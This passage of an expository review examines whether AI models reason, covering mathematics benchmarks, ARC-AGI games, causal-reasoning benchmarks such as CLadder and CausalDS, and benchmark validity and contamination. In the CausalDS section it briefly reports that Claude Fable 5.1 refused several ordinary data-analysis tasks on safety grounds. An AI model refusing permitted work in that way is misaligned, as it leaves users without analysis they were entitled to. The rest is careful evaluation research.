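The mathematics scores are also the closest thing to an update of GSM-Symbolic, which nobody seems to have rerun on the leading models of late 2026. On these questions the 16-in-a-row score was 98.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 83.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. A new name or a reordered sentence is much less likely to make the best current models answer wrongly than most of the models GSM-Symbolic tested, although the questions differ.

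These error rates are not typical of everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong during development. The questions are also only relatively easy. People working without tools got 90.8% of the final original questions right, which is lower than the best models' single-try scores. Nobody asked them the same question repeatedly, so there is no human figure to compare with the 86%.

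How hard a question is for people is a poor guide to how hard it is for models. Across 19 kinds of question, human and model accuracy had a rank correlation of −0.64. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models nearly always got right. The models did poorly at counting objects and reading text in pictures, which people found easy. Users therefore can't safely assume that a system that solves hard problems will also solve easy ones, though that would be a reasonable assumption about a human expert.

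### Learning the rules of a new game

Every altered question resembles some earlier one. The ARC-AGI benchmarks are designed to avoid this by using puzzles whose rules the solver has to discover. In the first two benchmarks, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must infer the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other, then apply it to a new grid. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best entry in the 2025 competition got 24% on the hidden puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, according to the organisers, ARC Prize.

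ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of 135 small games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out what each action does, and sometimes discover the goal. In Wu's terms, this tests making a map as well as using one, and the player must choose which observations to make. A blog post from that spring, *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*, gives scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7, against a human baseline of 100%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 reached 7.78% in July. Eight weeks later GPT-6 scored 99.95%, and in November GPT-6.2 scored 100%.

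ARC Prize says nobody can do well by memorising the games, since the organisers keep some of them hidden. But the scores can't show whether the models had become better at learning in general or had practised on similar games. Several models are still very weak at ARC-AGI-3 despite doing well on the grids. For example, Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. So a high score on one test of unfamiliar problems does not guarantee a high score on another.

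ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists Tycho, a system by Jens Lehmann, Andrei Aioanei and Sahar Vahdati, which scored 100% on the public games in July. Its language model can request that an explicit world model of a game be written as a program, tested against attempts to prove it wrong, and used for planning. Developers can study the public games in advance, so this result is weaker evidence than one on hidden games. Still, the program is the sort of inspectable, updatable record that Marcus wants AI systems to have. Tycho suggests that he may be right about the value of such models, and that a system built around a language model can acquire them as it plays.

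The games also let a player experiment by trying an action and seeing what it does, and a failed attempt does little harm. Someone choosing between treatments from past hospital records can't do this, however good they are at discovering rules.

### Theorems nobody had proved

A system cannot solve a previously unsolved problem by recalling the answer. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with internal Claude models. The hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns the zeros of the zeta function, which govern how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that it proves the correct statement. In *Alpöge/Claude proof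 of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reports that a separate check of all 175,187 files found no errors.

The Riemann hypothesis was one of many successes. djbinder (2026) recalls in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* that the headline news in mid-2025 was OpenAI and Google DeepMind winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students. By December 2026, AI systems and people with heavy AI assistance had solved dozens of open problems within a few months.

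In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) counted only 78 counterexamples, or 21%, among the results on 372 open problems that OpenAI released in October. This is evidence against the suspicion that AI systems mostly find counterexamples, which a fast computer can sometimes do by trying many candidates.

These results show that language models can do more than repeat answers from their training data. Shortcuts can't explain the machine-checked proofs, because a proof checker rejects an invalid argument even if it resembles a valid one.

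A more flexible kind of pattern matching, which reuses known methods in new places, is harder to rule out. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes finding a favourite trick of his, and two papers that used it, in OpenAI's solutions to two very different problems. Leech and colleagues describe another OpenAI result, a major step towards the Riemann hypothesis. The paper on that result presents its contribution as making two existing methods compatible.

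But mathematicians work this way too. Sauer says they have only a few tricks and apply them again and again, and he still called the solutions "deeply creative". In 2024, Mirzadeh and colleagues defined logical reasoning as using logical steps to reach a novel goal, and stressed novelty to exclude memorised solutions. By that definition, the systems that found these proofs were reasoning. Anyone who still calls this pattern matching needs to explain what a system would have to do differently to count as reasoning.

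New theorems don't show how often a system reasons correctly. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems and released results on 372, or roughly 9%. By 10 October it had withdrawn three of the proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics. A system that fails on nine problems out of ten can still transform mathematics, since a failed attempt wastes only computing time and a proof checker can catch the errors. In the terms of Kelly's table, a new theorem is evidence that a system can be right at least once, but a hospital needs a system that is right every time. Claude Fable 5.2, from the company whose internal models proved the Riemann hypothesis, got all 16 answers right in only 73.7% of the families of easy questions.

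Mathematics is also an unusually favourable domain for AI systems, as LeCun had already granted. A mathematical problem normally comes with its assumptions stated, and the task is to work out what follows from them. The kidney-stone problem requires only a few lines of arithmetic once somebody has decided that stone size influenced the doctors' choice of treatment. A system could prove the adjustment formula correctly and still misuse it by adjusting for blood pressure after the operation, which is an effect of the treatment rather than an influence on the choice of treatment.

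## Tests of causal reasoning

Deciding what to adjust for requires working out what follows from a causal claim, which is a different skill from knowing the claim. A language model can recall that smoking causes lung cancer, but to predict how a tobacco tax would change a town's cancer rate from facts about the town, it must do a calculation that probably appears in no text. To test whether a model can work out such consequences, researchers need questions that supply or invent the causal facts, so that recall doesn't help.

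*Contextual Causality with Large Language Models* (Zhao, Yan and Hu, 2026) also distinguishes general causal relations, such as smoking raising the risk of lung cancer, from causation in a particular case, such as whether smoking caused one patient's cancer. Doctors and courts usually have to judge particular cases.

### Questions written by a program

CLadder (Jin et al., 2023) is a program that generates causal questions. It picks a small causal diagram, a type of question and a set of probabilities, then uses templates to turn them into a short story that ends in a yes-or-no question. It calculates the correct answer from the full causal model. The ten types of question cover all three rungs of Pearl's ladder. Some stories use nonsense words, so a model can't answer them by repeating familiar causal facts, as a causal parrot would.

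The program can also produce new questions, which seemed to solve the contamination problem. More than 20 later studies used CLadder data to evaluate language models, and several papers cited the results as evidence that the models can reason about causes.

Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, generated 9,866 new questions and gave them to models released over several years. GPT-3.5 scored 55.5%, little better than guessing. GPT-4 scored 71.0%, and recent models that reason at length scored more than 90%. The researchers then examined what one can conclude from such a score.

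### Right answers without the graph

Here is a question in CLadder's style, with an invented story. Taking a supplement affects how well people sleep, and both the supplement and sleep affect health. Among people who don't take the supplement, 40% are healthy, compared with 65% of those who do. Will taking the supplement make people more likely to be healthy?

The answer is yes, because 65 is more than 40. Someone could get it right without reading the first sentence about sleep or knowing what a cause is. Clarke and colleagues found that nearly all of CLadder's questions about the effect of a treatment can be answered this way, by comparing the first two probabilities and checking whether the question says "increase" or "decrease". The first two are enough even when a question contains seven.

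Comparing the two numbers is also sound reasoning in this story, because nothing confounds the supplement's effect on health. The same comparison would be unsound in the kidney stone example, where it favors the worse treatment. A test with many such reversals would distinguish a model that uses the graph from one that only compares two numbers. CLadder must contain very few reversals, because otherwise the comparison would fail more often.

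To find out how well such shortcuts work, Clarke and colleagues trained a random forest, a simple classifier that takes a vote among many decision trees. They gave it only superficial features of each question, such as its length, the first, second and last probabilities, and whether it contained words like "not" or "increase". It correctly answered 87% of the questions it had not been trained on.

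| | All questions | Effect of a treatment | Collider bias | Deterministic counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 86.8% | 96.8% | 100% | 48.6% |
| GPT-4 | 71.0% | 98.5% | 62.5% | 67.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.3% | 94.2% | 50.7% | 62.2% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 91.7% | 99.6% | 58.6% | 88.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.4% | 96.2% | 56.9% | 70.1% |
| GPT-5.5 with reasoning | 94.7% | 99.6% | 94.5% | 94.0% |
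| GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning | 93.5% | 99.1% | 69.7% | 93.4% |

The researchers also deleted parts of the questions. Without the causal graph and the background conditions, the effects are no longer identifiable, yet the accuracy of five leading models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. When the researchers deleted the first probability, the second, or all of them, accuracy fell further but stayed 11 to 21 points above chance.

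Other deletions changed accuracy far more than they should have. GPT-5.2 answered one question correctly in all 100 runs, but got it wrong nearly every time after the researchers removed "hard" from "hard-working". On an almost identical question about other variables, it was right in only 8% of runs, and removing any of several unimportant words raised that to nearly 100%.

### Have the models learned the test?

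Clarke and colleagues conclude that a high CLadder score doesn't show formal causal reasoning. They have good grounds, since a classifier that cannot read the story scores 87%. They think the most likely explanation for leading models' scores is that the models were trained on CLadder questions and learned the program's patterns.

Such exposure is possible. Copies of CLadder questions are widespread on the web, and the paper cites another team's observation that OpenAI's o4-mini wrote CLadder-style text unprompted. The patterns are also easy to learn. Four open-weight models that scored between 52% and 64% before training all passed 80% after training on 2,000 examples, and 94% after 16,000.

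But the results in the table above don't fit this explanation well. A collider is a common effect of two variables. For example, illness and injury both put people in hospital, so they may be correlated among hospital patients even though neither causes the other. In CLadder's questions about collider bias, the right answer to "does X affect Y?" is always no, whatever the correlation in the question. The forest learned this pattern perfectly, but GPT-5.2 with reasoning got 58.6%, which suggests that it had neither learned the pattern nor understood colliders very well.

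On deterministic counterfactuals, where fixed rules determine the outcome, the forest did no better than chance, but GPT-5.5 with reasoning scored 94.0%. The leading models therefore succeeded on questions that these shortcuts can't answer, though some failed on questions that the shortcuts answer perfectly. Reasoning at length also raised GPT-5.2's overall score by 15 points. Exposure to CLadder would have given the model the same patterns with or without long reasoning, and comparing two numbers hardly requires it, so neither readily explains the gain.

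The deletion results are also weaker evidence against the models than they seem. Clarke and colleagues expected a model that reasons properly to fall to 50% accuracy once it could no longer calculate the answer. But CLadder accepts only yes or no, so the model has to guess, and a sensible guess can be right more than half the time. If the graph is deleted but two success rates remain, the best guess is usually that the treatment with the higher rate works better. If the numbers are deleted, the model can use common sense about the story. Some questions can also be answered from the graph alone. For example, if two variables have a common effect and no other connection, neither affects the other, whatever the probabilities.

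It is hard to tell how much the models relied on common sense. They did not need it when the questions were complete, since GPT-5.5 with reasoning scored about 94% on stories with nonsense words and 95% on stories that contradict common sense. But the questions with deletions used ordinary stories. Repeating the deletions on stories with nonsense words would show how much of the remaining 11 to 21 points came from knowledge about the world.

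None of this explains why a model would get a probability question right only when the prompt includes the word "hard". That result is the best evidence that at least GPT-5.2 sometimes reaches its answers by an unsound method, whether or not it learned that method from CLadder.

### A benchmark on which every model scores 50%

Clarke and colleagues argue that a model with general causal skills should also do well on CounterBench, a similar benchmark by another team. Its counterfactual questions use abstract variable names. On 1,200 of these questions, nine results from GPT models ranged from 48.6% to 52.2%, compared with 50% for guessing.

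The researchers asked for one-word answers, which may have hurt the models that answered immediately, since they could not write out the causal steps. But GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 50.3% and 52.1% even with reasoning switched on, so the prompt cannot fully explain the low scores.

A result this uniform casts doubt on the benchmark as well as the models. If the questions were merely hard, GPT-5.6 Sol should do better than GPT-3.5. Abstract names can't explain the failure either, because GPT-5.5 handles nonsense words well in CLadder. The answer key might contain errors or depend on a convention that the questions don't state. Until someone works through a sample by hand, the scores are weak evidence that the models can't reason about counterfactuals.

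A random forest scored 79.1% on the same questions, far better than any language model. Clarke and colleagues do not say which questions they trained it on, but they write that it "transfers", which suggests CLadder. If so, the two benchmarks share patterns that predict the answers, although it is odd for a forest that scored at chance on CLadder's deterministic counterfactuals to do so well on CounterBench's. If they trained it on CounterBench instead, the score shows that CounterBench has superficial patterns of its own.

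The open-weight models' results raise a similar problem. After training on CLadder questions, these models scored between 59.2% and 71.5% on CounterBench, up from about 50%. If the GPT models had learned the same patterns from the web, they should have improved too. Clarke and colleagues acknowledge that the leading models don't seem to use the features that the forest and the retrained models use. This weakens their explanation of the high CLadder scores and leaves it unclear how the leading models answer CLadder's questions correctly.

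### New stories and raw data

CLadder provides all the probabilities the model needs, and every question has an answer, but a data analyst has neither advantage. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) is a benchmark that gives an AI agent a story and a table of data. The agent writes code to analyse the data and has to decide whether the question can be answered at all.

A program draws a random causal graph and turns it into a structural causal model. A language model gives the variables realistic names and writes a story about them, and further checks compare the story with the graph. The structural causal model then generates a table of data. In the harder versions, the table replaces some variables with several noisy measurements and includes their true values in only a few rows. The grader uses the graph and the equations to calculate the right answers, but the agent never sees them.

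In one story, farmers irrigate their land if the subsidy is large enough and the subsoil lets water through. Irrigation increases soil erosion, while permeable subsoil reduces it. Permeability is therefore a confounder, but the farmers' records don't include it, so one cannot adjust for it.

The subsidy changes who irrigates and affects erosion in no other way, which makes it what economists call an instrument. Researchers can use it to estimate the effect of irrigation on farms whose decision to irrigate depends on it. But they can't use it to estimate the effect on farms whose subsoil is so impermeable that they would never irrigate. The average effect over all farms includes those farms, so it is not identifiable, and the correct response is to abstain.

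Leban and colleagues tested twelve models three times each on a realistic exam of 100 tasks and a hard exam of 200. When asked to list the cause-and-effect links a story implied, the models gave a perfect answer in 606 of 612 attempts. Three of the six misses were refusals by Claude Fable 5.1 on safety grounds.

The best model, GPT-6 Astra, also passed 96.1% of the tasks on the realistic exam that have a single right answer, such as yes, no or "not identifiable". There were only 34 such tasks, so it made about four mistakes across three runs. On the hard exam, which had 97 such tasks, it passed 90.4% of them.

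Deciding when to abstain separated the models much more. On the realistic exam, 16 of the 34 tasks required it.

| | Realistic: answerable questions | Realistic: abstention | Hard: answerable questions | Hard: abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.3% | 95.8% | 77.9% | 99.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 98.0% | 48.0% | 85.1% | 83.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 98.0% | 54.6% | 85.0% | 74.2% |

(The abstention columns also count cases where a model declined to answer a question that it could have answered.)

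On the realistic exam, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Kimi K2.6 answered nearly every identifiable question correctly but abstained on only about half of the unidentifiable ones. The most common reasoning error on both exams was claiming that an effect was identifiable when it wasn't, usually because the story contained an instrument. This is a serious error if the model then reports a number. But a human analyst might explicitly assume that irrigation has the same effect on every farm, which would make the average effect identifiable, and the grading gives no credit for such an answer.

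GPT-6 Astra's 90.4% on the hard exam also combines almost perfect decisions about when to abstain with wrong answers to more than a fifth of the answerable questions. Abstaining whenever a story mentions something unobserved would not have worked, because 30 of the hard tasks have a "front-door" structure, where one can work out the effect despite a hidden confounder by following it through an intermediate variable.

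The models' estimates of their own uncertainty were poor. Some tasks required an interval with a 95% chance of containing the true effect, but on both exams the models' intervals contained it less than 95% of the time. In three quarters of the misses, the estimate in the middle was about right but the interval was too narrow. For example, if a drug prevents 44 deaths per thousand and a model gives an interval of 39 to 41, the estimate is close, but a doctor who relies on the interval would wrongly treat the figure as settled.

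CausalDS gives stronger evidence of causal skill than CLadder does, because its stories vary more and the agent has to calculate from raw data. But its program is also public, so future models might learn its patterns. The near-perfect recovery of causal structure is little evidence that the agent can discover causes. The checks on each story ensure that it mentions every arrow in the graph, so the agent can find the arrows by reading carefully, which it couldn't do with records like those of the kidney-stone patients.

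### Once, or every time

As with the easy questions that Kelly and colleagues asked many times over, one can score a model on being right in at least one of k attempts or in all k. If it answers a question correctly c times in n attempts, the chances for k attempts picked at random are

any of k: 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

all of k: C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is again the number of ways to pick b things from a. A model that is right 7 times out of 10 has a 99% chance of at least one right answer in three attempts, but only a 29% chance of three.

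Leban and colleagues report both scores for their three runs:

| | Realistic: any of 3 | Realistic: all 3 | Hard: any of 3 | Hard: all 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 94.1% | 94.8% | 86.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 79.4% | 61.8% | 90.7% | 81.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 94.1% | 70.6% | 90.7% | 63.9% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 79.4% | 41.2% | 75.3% | 32.0% |

On the hard exam, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.5 could each solve 90.7% of the tasks at least once. But Claude solved 81.4% every time and GPT-5.5 only 63.9%. (Claude's lower scores on the realistic exam partly reflect its refusals. For the hard exam, the researchers left out stories that it had refused in an earlier check.)

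One success in several attempts is enough for a mathematician with a proof checker, but the farmers' records have no such checker. If one run estimates the effect of irrigation and another abstains, the data cannot show which is right, because they fit more than one answer. Anyone who has to act on a single run therefore needs the score for success on all k attempts.

In a longer test with ten attempts per task, GPT-6 Astra's two scores stayed close together as k grew, while those of GLM 5.3 and Qwen 3.6 35B moved far apart. The answers that changed between attempts were mostly intervals and decisions to abstain, so the models were less consistent in judging how much they could conclude than in estimating effects.

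### How much will it change?

Most of CLadder's questions are only about whether an effect exists or which direction it goes, but a decision often depends on the effect's size. In *CIVWORLDBENCH*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested predictions of effect size with Freeciv, a strategy game in which computer-controlled civilisations trade, form alliances and fight. They saved a game, then continued it both with and without a single change, such as a different amount of money in a treasury. Models were given reports of the game up to that point and forecast what would happen in each version.

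If d is the actual effect of a change and d̂ the effect a model predicts, its score is

1 − Σ|d̂ − d| / Σ|d|.

A perfect forecast scores 1, and predicting no effect scores 0. If a change adds 10 cities to a civilisation, a model that predicts 25 added cities has the direction right but scores −0.5, because it is off by 15, while predicting no effect would be off by only 10.

Most of the eleven models predicted the direction of effects better than chance. But in the main setting, all eleven scored below zero on predicting the size of effects, from −0.08 for Claude Opus 5 to −0.65 for gpt-oss-120b, so they would have done better by predicting no change. Chance events in the game limited the best achievable score to about 0.39, but they can't explain scores below zero. The models overreacted, changing their forecasts about as much for placebo edits, which had little or no effect, as for real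 ones.

A model could forecast well and still predict effects poorly. GLM-5.3 was the best of the eleven models at predicting how a game would continue when nobody interfered, but it scored −0.25 on predicting the size of effects and was no better than chance at working out the civilisations' hidden personalities.

The models may have lacked knowledge of this game more than the ability to reason about interventions. The researchers had modified it, and the reports didn't explain all its rules. When the researchers gave GPT-5.6 Sol tools and a manual of rules and regularities drawn from other games, its score for size rose from −0.60 to +0.13. Sol also improved when it had to write a simulator of the game and base its forecasts on that. An explicit world model seems to help here, as it did for Tycho in the ARC-AGI games.

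Pictures offer another way to test predictions about interventions. For *CCRV-Bench*, Gao, Wu and Chang (2026) asked 14 models about cause and effect in 100 photographs, for instance what would happen to an object if somebody removed its support. They then made the questions harder in several ways, such as replacing object names with labels like "Node_A" or requiring the model to point to the right part of the picture.

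Without these changes, the models averaged 82% on predicting the outcome of an intervention and 74% on identifying what was acting on what. With them, the averages fell to about 59% and 62%. One plausible reason for the larger drop on interventions is that models can often answer those questions from common sense, without looking at the picture. For example, it is easy to guess what happens to a cup when the table under it disappears. But some of the changes mainly tested whether a model could follow formatting instructions, so the drop in scores doesn't measure causal reasoning alone.

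### Questions with no single right answer

*The Illusion of What If* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) presents WhatIfBench, a benchmark of 220 questions like "What would have happened if smartphones had never caught on?" The questions cover science, history and society, and come from websites where people discuss them. Nobody can calculate the answers, but some are better argued than others, so WhatIfBench scores the explanation rather than the conclusion.

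GPT-5.4 breaks each answer into claims and the causal links between them. Each answer gets two scores. The first is the share of links that the answer supports, rather than just mentioning two events together. The second measures how well the answer meets requirements written for that question, such as keeping to the premise, covering the main mechanisms and admitting uncertainty. The final score is the average of the two.

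GPT-5.5 came first with 64.6 out of 100, ahead of Claude Opus 4.7 with 59.1. All six models tested date from the first half of 2026 or earlier, and newer ones have since replaced them. The most common fault among weak answers was a gap in the causal chain, where a model named a plausible consequence without explaining how it would happen. Many weak answers also drifted from the premise back to the world as it is. This happened in 14.5% of GPT-5.5's weak answers and in 30% to 39% of the other models'.

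The final scores agreed fairly well with people's, with a correlation of 0.83, compared with 0.94 between different people, but the judge came from the same company as the winner. The first score gives credit for a clearly stated causal link even if the link is false, so GPT-5.5's 64.6 doesn't mean it was right about two thirds of the time. WhatIfBench tests whether a model can explain a chain of consequences, which helps readers check its reasoning, but it can't show whether those consequences would really have followed.

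### What models can do with causes, and what nobody has tested

By late 2026, the best models could reliably read a causal structure from a story that states it explicitly, and calculate the effect of an intervention from the necessary numbers. GPT-6 Astra could also tell very accurately whether an effect was identifiable, which most other models could not do consistently. All the models were weaker at stating how uncertain an estimate was, and those tested on Freeciv were poor at judging the size of effects in a world whose rules they had to infer.

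Researchers have hardly tested whether a model can find the right causal structure when nobody has written it down. A person who has only the kidney-stone records would first have to find out how the doctors chose treatments. A person who is asked why a particular patient died may face a long file, several causes of different strength and important facts that nobody recorded. Zhao and colleagues found that most benchmarks for questions like this draw on news, Wikipedia or general knowledge instead of clinical records or legal documents. They also found that models do well at choosing the likelier cause in a passage of a few sentences, but much worse at estimating how strongly each of several causes contributed to an event in a long text.

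Testing causal reasoning on real cases is difficult partly because they don't come with known answers. In CausalDS, the researchers can calculate what would have happened to a farm without irrigation because they wrote the equations. For the kidney-stone patient whose treatment failed, two causal models that fit all the records gave very different chances that the other treatment would have worked. An examiner who didn't know which model was true couldn't mark either answer wrong without making an assumption, but could check whether a system identified that the records were not enough to settle the question.

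## What a benchmark score can and cannot establish

Even if an examiner marks every answer correctly, a score of 90% on a reasoning benchmark shows only that a model gave the right answers to nine tenths of a particular set of questions. Somebody who concludes that the model can reason, and then relies on it in a hospital, is also assuming that:

- the model did not meet the questions, or close variants of them, in training
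- it could not have found the answers without the reasoning that the test's designers had in mind
- the questions fairly represent the problems that call for such reasoning
- the score describes an ordinary attempt, not the best of several
- the hospital's questions and conditions will resemble those of the test.

Any of these can be false while the score stays at 90%.

### Does the test measure reasoning?

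Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability its designers claim it measures. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers wanted to test for things nobody can observe directly, such as personality. Reasoning can't be observed directly either, because an examiner sees only answers.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed how designers of language-model benchmarks deal with this. The review started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and screening with GPT-4o mini left 522. Then 29 experts checked those by hand, kept the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark, and answered a fixed set of questions about each.

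About 78% of the papers defined what they were testing, but nearly half of the definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 53% of the papers offered any evidence that their benchmark had construct validity. These figures are approximate because reviewers who read the same papers agreed only moderately. They also cover only what the papers reported, and a benchmark may be valid even if its paper offered no evidence of validity.

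Only 17% of the benchmarks drew any of their questions at random from a defined range. Bean and colleagues illustrate the risk of not doing so with AIME, a mathematics contest that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers that are easy to work with, so a good score doesn't predict how well a model handles awkward ones.

Only 16% of the papers used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. A score of 90% on a 100-question test has a margin of error of about 6 points either way from chance alone. Publishing only the best of several runs also inflates the score. If a model has an independent 87% chance of getting each question right, its best score in five runs will average about 91%.

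Another way to check construct validity is to compare benchmarks with one another. If reasoning and knowledge are distinct abilities, two reasoning tests should rank models more similarly than a reasoning test and a knowledge test do. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that the rankings often agreed as well across the two categories as within them. Among benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusing harmful requests, a shared scoring format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared subject did.

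This means a high rank on a reasoning benchmark is weak evidence of reasoning in particular, but it doesn't show that reasoning and knowledge are the same thing. Training a larger model on more text may improve both, and Desai and colleagues did not correct for such general differences between models.

### Answers without reasoning

Companies rarely disclose their training data, so contamination is hard to measure from outside. In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) instead searched the web for questions from 12 multiple-choice benchmarks. They found 47% of TruthfulQA, a popular benchmark about common misconceptions, online with the answers. Models tended to score higher on the questions that the search found, though widely copied questions could also be easier, which may explain some of the difference. The search also missed many questions that people could find by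 hand.

A model can also exploit cues in questions it has never seen. Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024), in *Leaving the barn door open for Clever Hans*, looked for such cues in 19 benchmarks, including tests of causal, legal and spatial reasoning. They trained simple classifiers on the words and word pairs in each question, or on measures of its readability, and scored them by

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ),

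where Pₒ is the share of right answers and Pₑ the share expected from guessing. A classifier that gets 80% right on a test with two choices scores (0.8 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.6. On 9 of the 19 benchmarks the classifiers scored above 0.2, the researchers' threshold for detectable agreement, and on a few they scored above 0.6.

Language models from several companies, including OpenAI and Meta, did somewhat better on the questions that the classifiers got right. The models may have used cues similar to those the classifiers used, but Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that those questions could simply be easier.

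Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, gave their classifier even less information. They used only six superficial features of each TruthfulQA answer, such as its length, hedging and number of negative words, and left out the questions. The classifier still distinguished right answers from wrong ones 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The number of negative words helped most, probably because correcting a misconception often means denying it.

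On the study's 13 other benchmarks, the same six features ranged from almost useless to nearly sufficient for telling right answers from wrong ones. In HaluEval QA, which tests whether a model can spot invented answers, the wrong answers averaged 11.2 words and the right ones 2.3. A classifier using the six features ranked a random right answer above a random wrong one 97% of the time. On MedHallu, a similar medical benchmark, it did so 82% of the time. Namjoo and colleagues then removed the most revealing pairs from TruthfulQA, leaving 476 of 790, and the classifier's score on that benchmark fell from 72% to 53%. The cleaned version may still contain cues that the six features don't capture.

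A model that answers correctly without seeing the question isn't always taking a shortcut, though. Balepur and colleagues give an example in which the choices are styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model might pick the can because it is the only choice related to drinks. Or it might work out that the question is probably about recycling, and pick the can because it is recyclable. *BenchMarker* therefore asks models to guess the missing question, and counts a right answer as a shortcut only if the guess is wrong.

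Benchmark designers can remove the cues in multiple-choice options by having models write their own answers. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) recommends this, with another language model comparing each answer to a reference. Models score lower in this format, but the missing cues may not be the reason, because recognising a right answer is often easier than producing one.

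### Four explanations of a high score

All these audits examine the benchmark, so they can show that a shortcut exists but not that a particular model used it. A tester has to change something and see what happens to find out how a model reached its score. When a program generates the questions, as in CLadder, a high score could come from recall, a shortcut that works only for that generator, a collection of heuristics that each work in some cases, or a general procedure that works in all of them.

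| | Reword the questions | Remove information needed for the answer | Train a simple model on surface features | Use a new generator | Make the questions harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Recall** | Score falls, unless the originals remain recognisable | Score holds while the originals remain recognisable | Simple model does badly on new questions | Score falls to chance | Score falls to chance |
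| **Generator-specific shortcut** | Score holds if the cue survives | Score holds if the cue survives | Simple model does well, if it can detect the cue | Score falls to chance, unless the cue is the same | Score holds if the cue survives |
| **Collection of heuristics** | Score mostly holds, with odd failures | Score falls partway | Simple model beats chance but not the language model | Score falls partway, more on some questions than others | Score falls, more on some questions than others |
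| **General procedure** | Score holds | Score falls to that of a good guess, or the model abstains | No prediction | Score holds | Score holds until the work gets too long |

The last row has no prediction for the simple model because a benchmark can contain a shortcut that a competent model doesn't need. A real model may also fit several rows at once. On CLadder, for example, a simple classifier scored 87%, but the best language models also solved questions on which the classifier did no better than chance.

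A purely behavioural test cannot distinguish a general procedure from a collection of heuristics that covers every case in the test. There are about 10⁴⁰ pairs of numbers with up to 20 digits, so a model that adds a million pairs correctly has been tested on only one pair in 10³⁴. Failures can be just as ambiguous. The Manhattan taxi network's failures were ambiguous until researchers looked inside the network.

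A test can still establish how often a system fails, whatever the mechanism. If a system fails on a share p of all questions, its chance of answering n randomly chosen questions without a mistake is (1 − p)ⁿ. This drops below 5% when p is above roughly 3/n. So after 3,000 right answers in a row, we can be fairly confident that the failure rate is below 0.1%, as long as later questions come from the same source as the test. If they come from a different source, the four explanations predict different results, so it matters which one is true.

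### A machine that looks up every answer

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stores every possible sensible conversation. Whenever somebody types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation whose beginning matches the exchange so far and gives the next line. It could pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by exchanging messages with both. Block meant the example to show that a machine can behave intelligently in conversation without being intelligent.

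The usual reply is that nobody could build Block's machine. If each word in a 100-word conversation had only ten sensible continuations, there would be 10¹⁰⁰ conversations to store, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. Millière and Buckner add that language models differ from it in practice, because they can memorise only a limited amount and they produce text that appears nowhere in their training data.

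Block could grant all this, since he was arguing about what intelligence is, not about what engineers can build. The reply is still a good point about evidence, because a system that succeeds on far more cases than it could store must be doing something other than looking up answers. But a benchmark with 1,000 fixed questions, unlike an open-ended conversation, has few enough answers for a system to store them all. The reply also doesn't rule out shortcuts and heuristics, which need very little storage. Millière and Buckner describe a more sophisticated sceptic, who accepts that models produce new text but holds that they succeed only on tasks similar enough to their training examples.

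In *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) reach a sceptical conclusion mainly from how language models work. They argue that a model asked who first walked on the Moon merely gives the most likely continuation of the text, and that its output resembles reasoning because it learned from people who reasoned. This argument comes close to the redescription fallacy, and Othello-GPT is a counterexample to that kind of inference. Their distinction between proposing an explanation and checking it is more convincing. A benchmark that marks only final answers doesn't test whether a model would notice that its explanation was wrong.

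### Competence and performance

Cognitive scientists distinguish a system's competence, what it can do, from its performance on a particular occasion. Millière and Buckner warn that a system can perform well without competence or poorly despite having it. Contamination and shortcuts can cause the first, and an obstacle unrelated to the ability can cause the second, as when a student who knows calculus fails an exam in a language she reads poorly.

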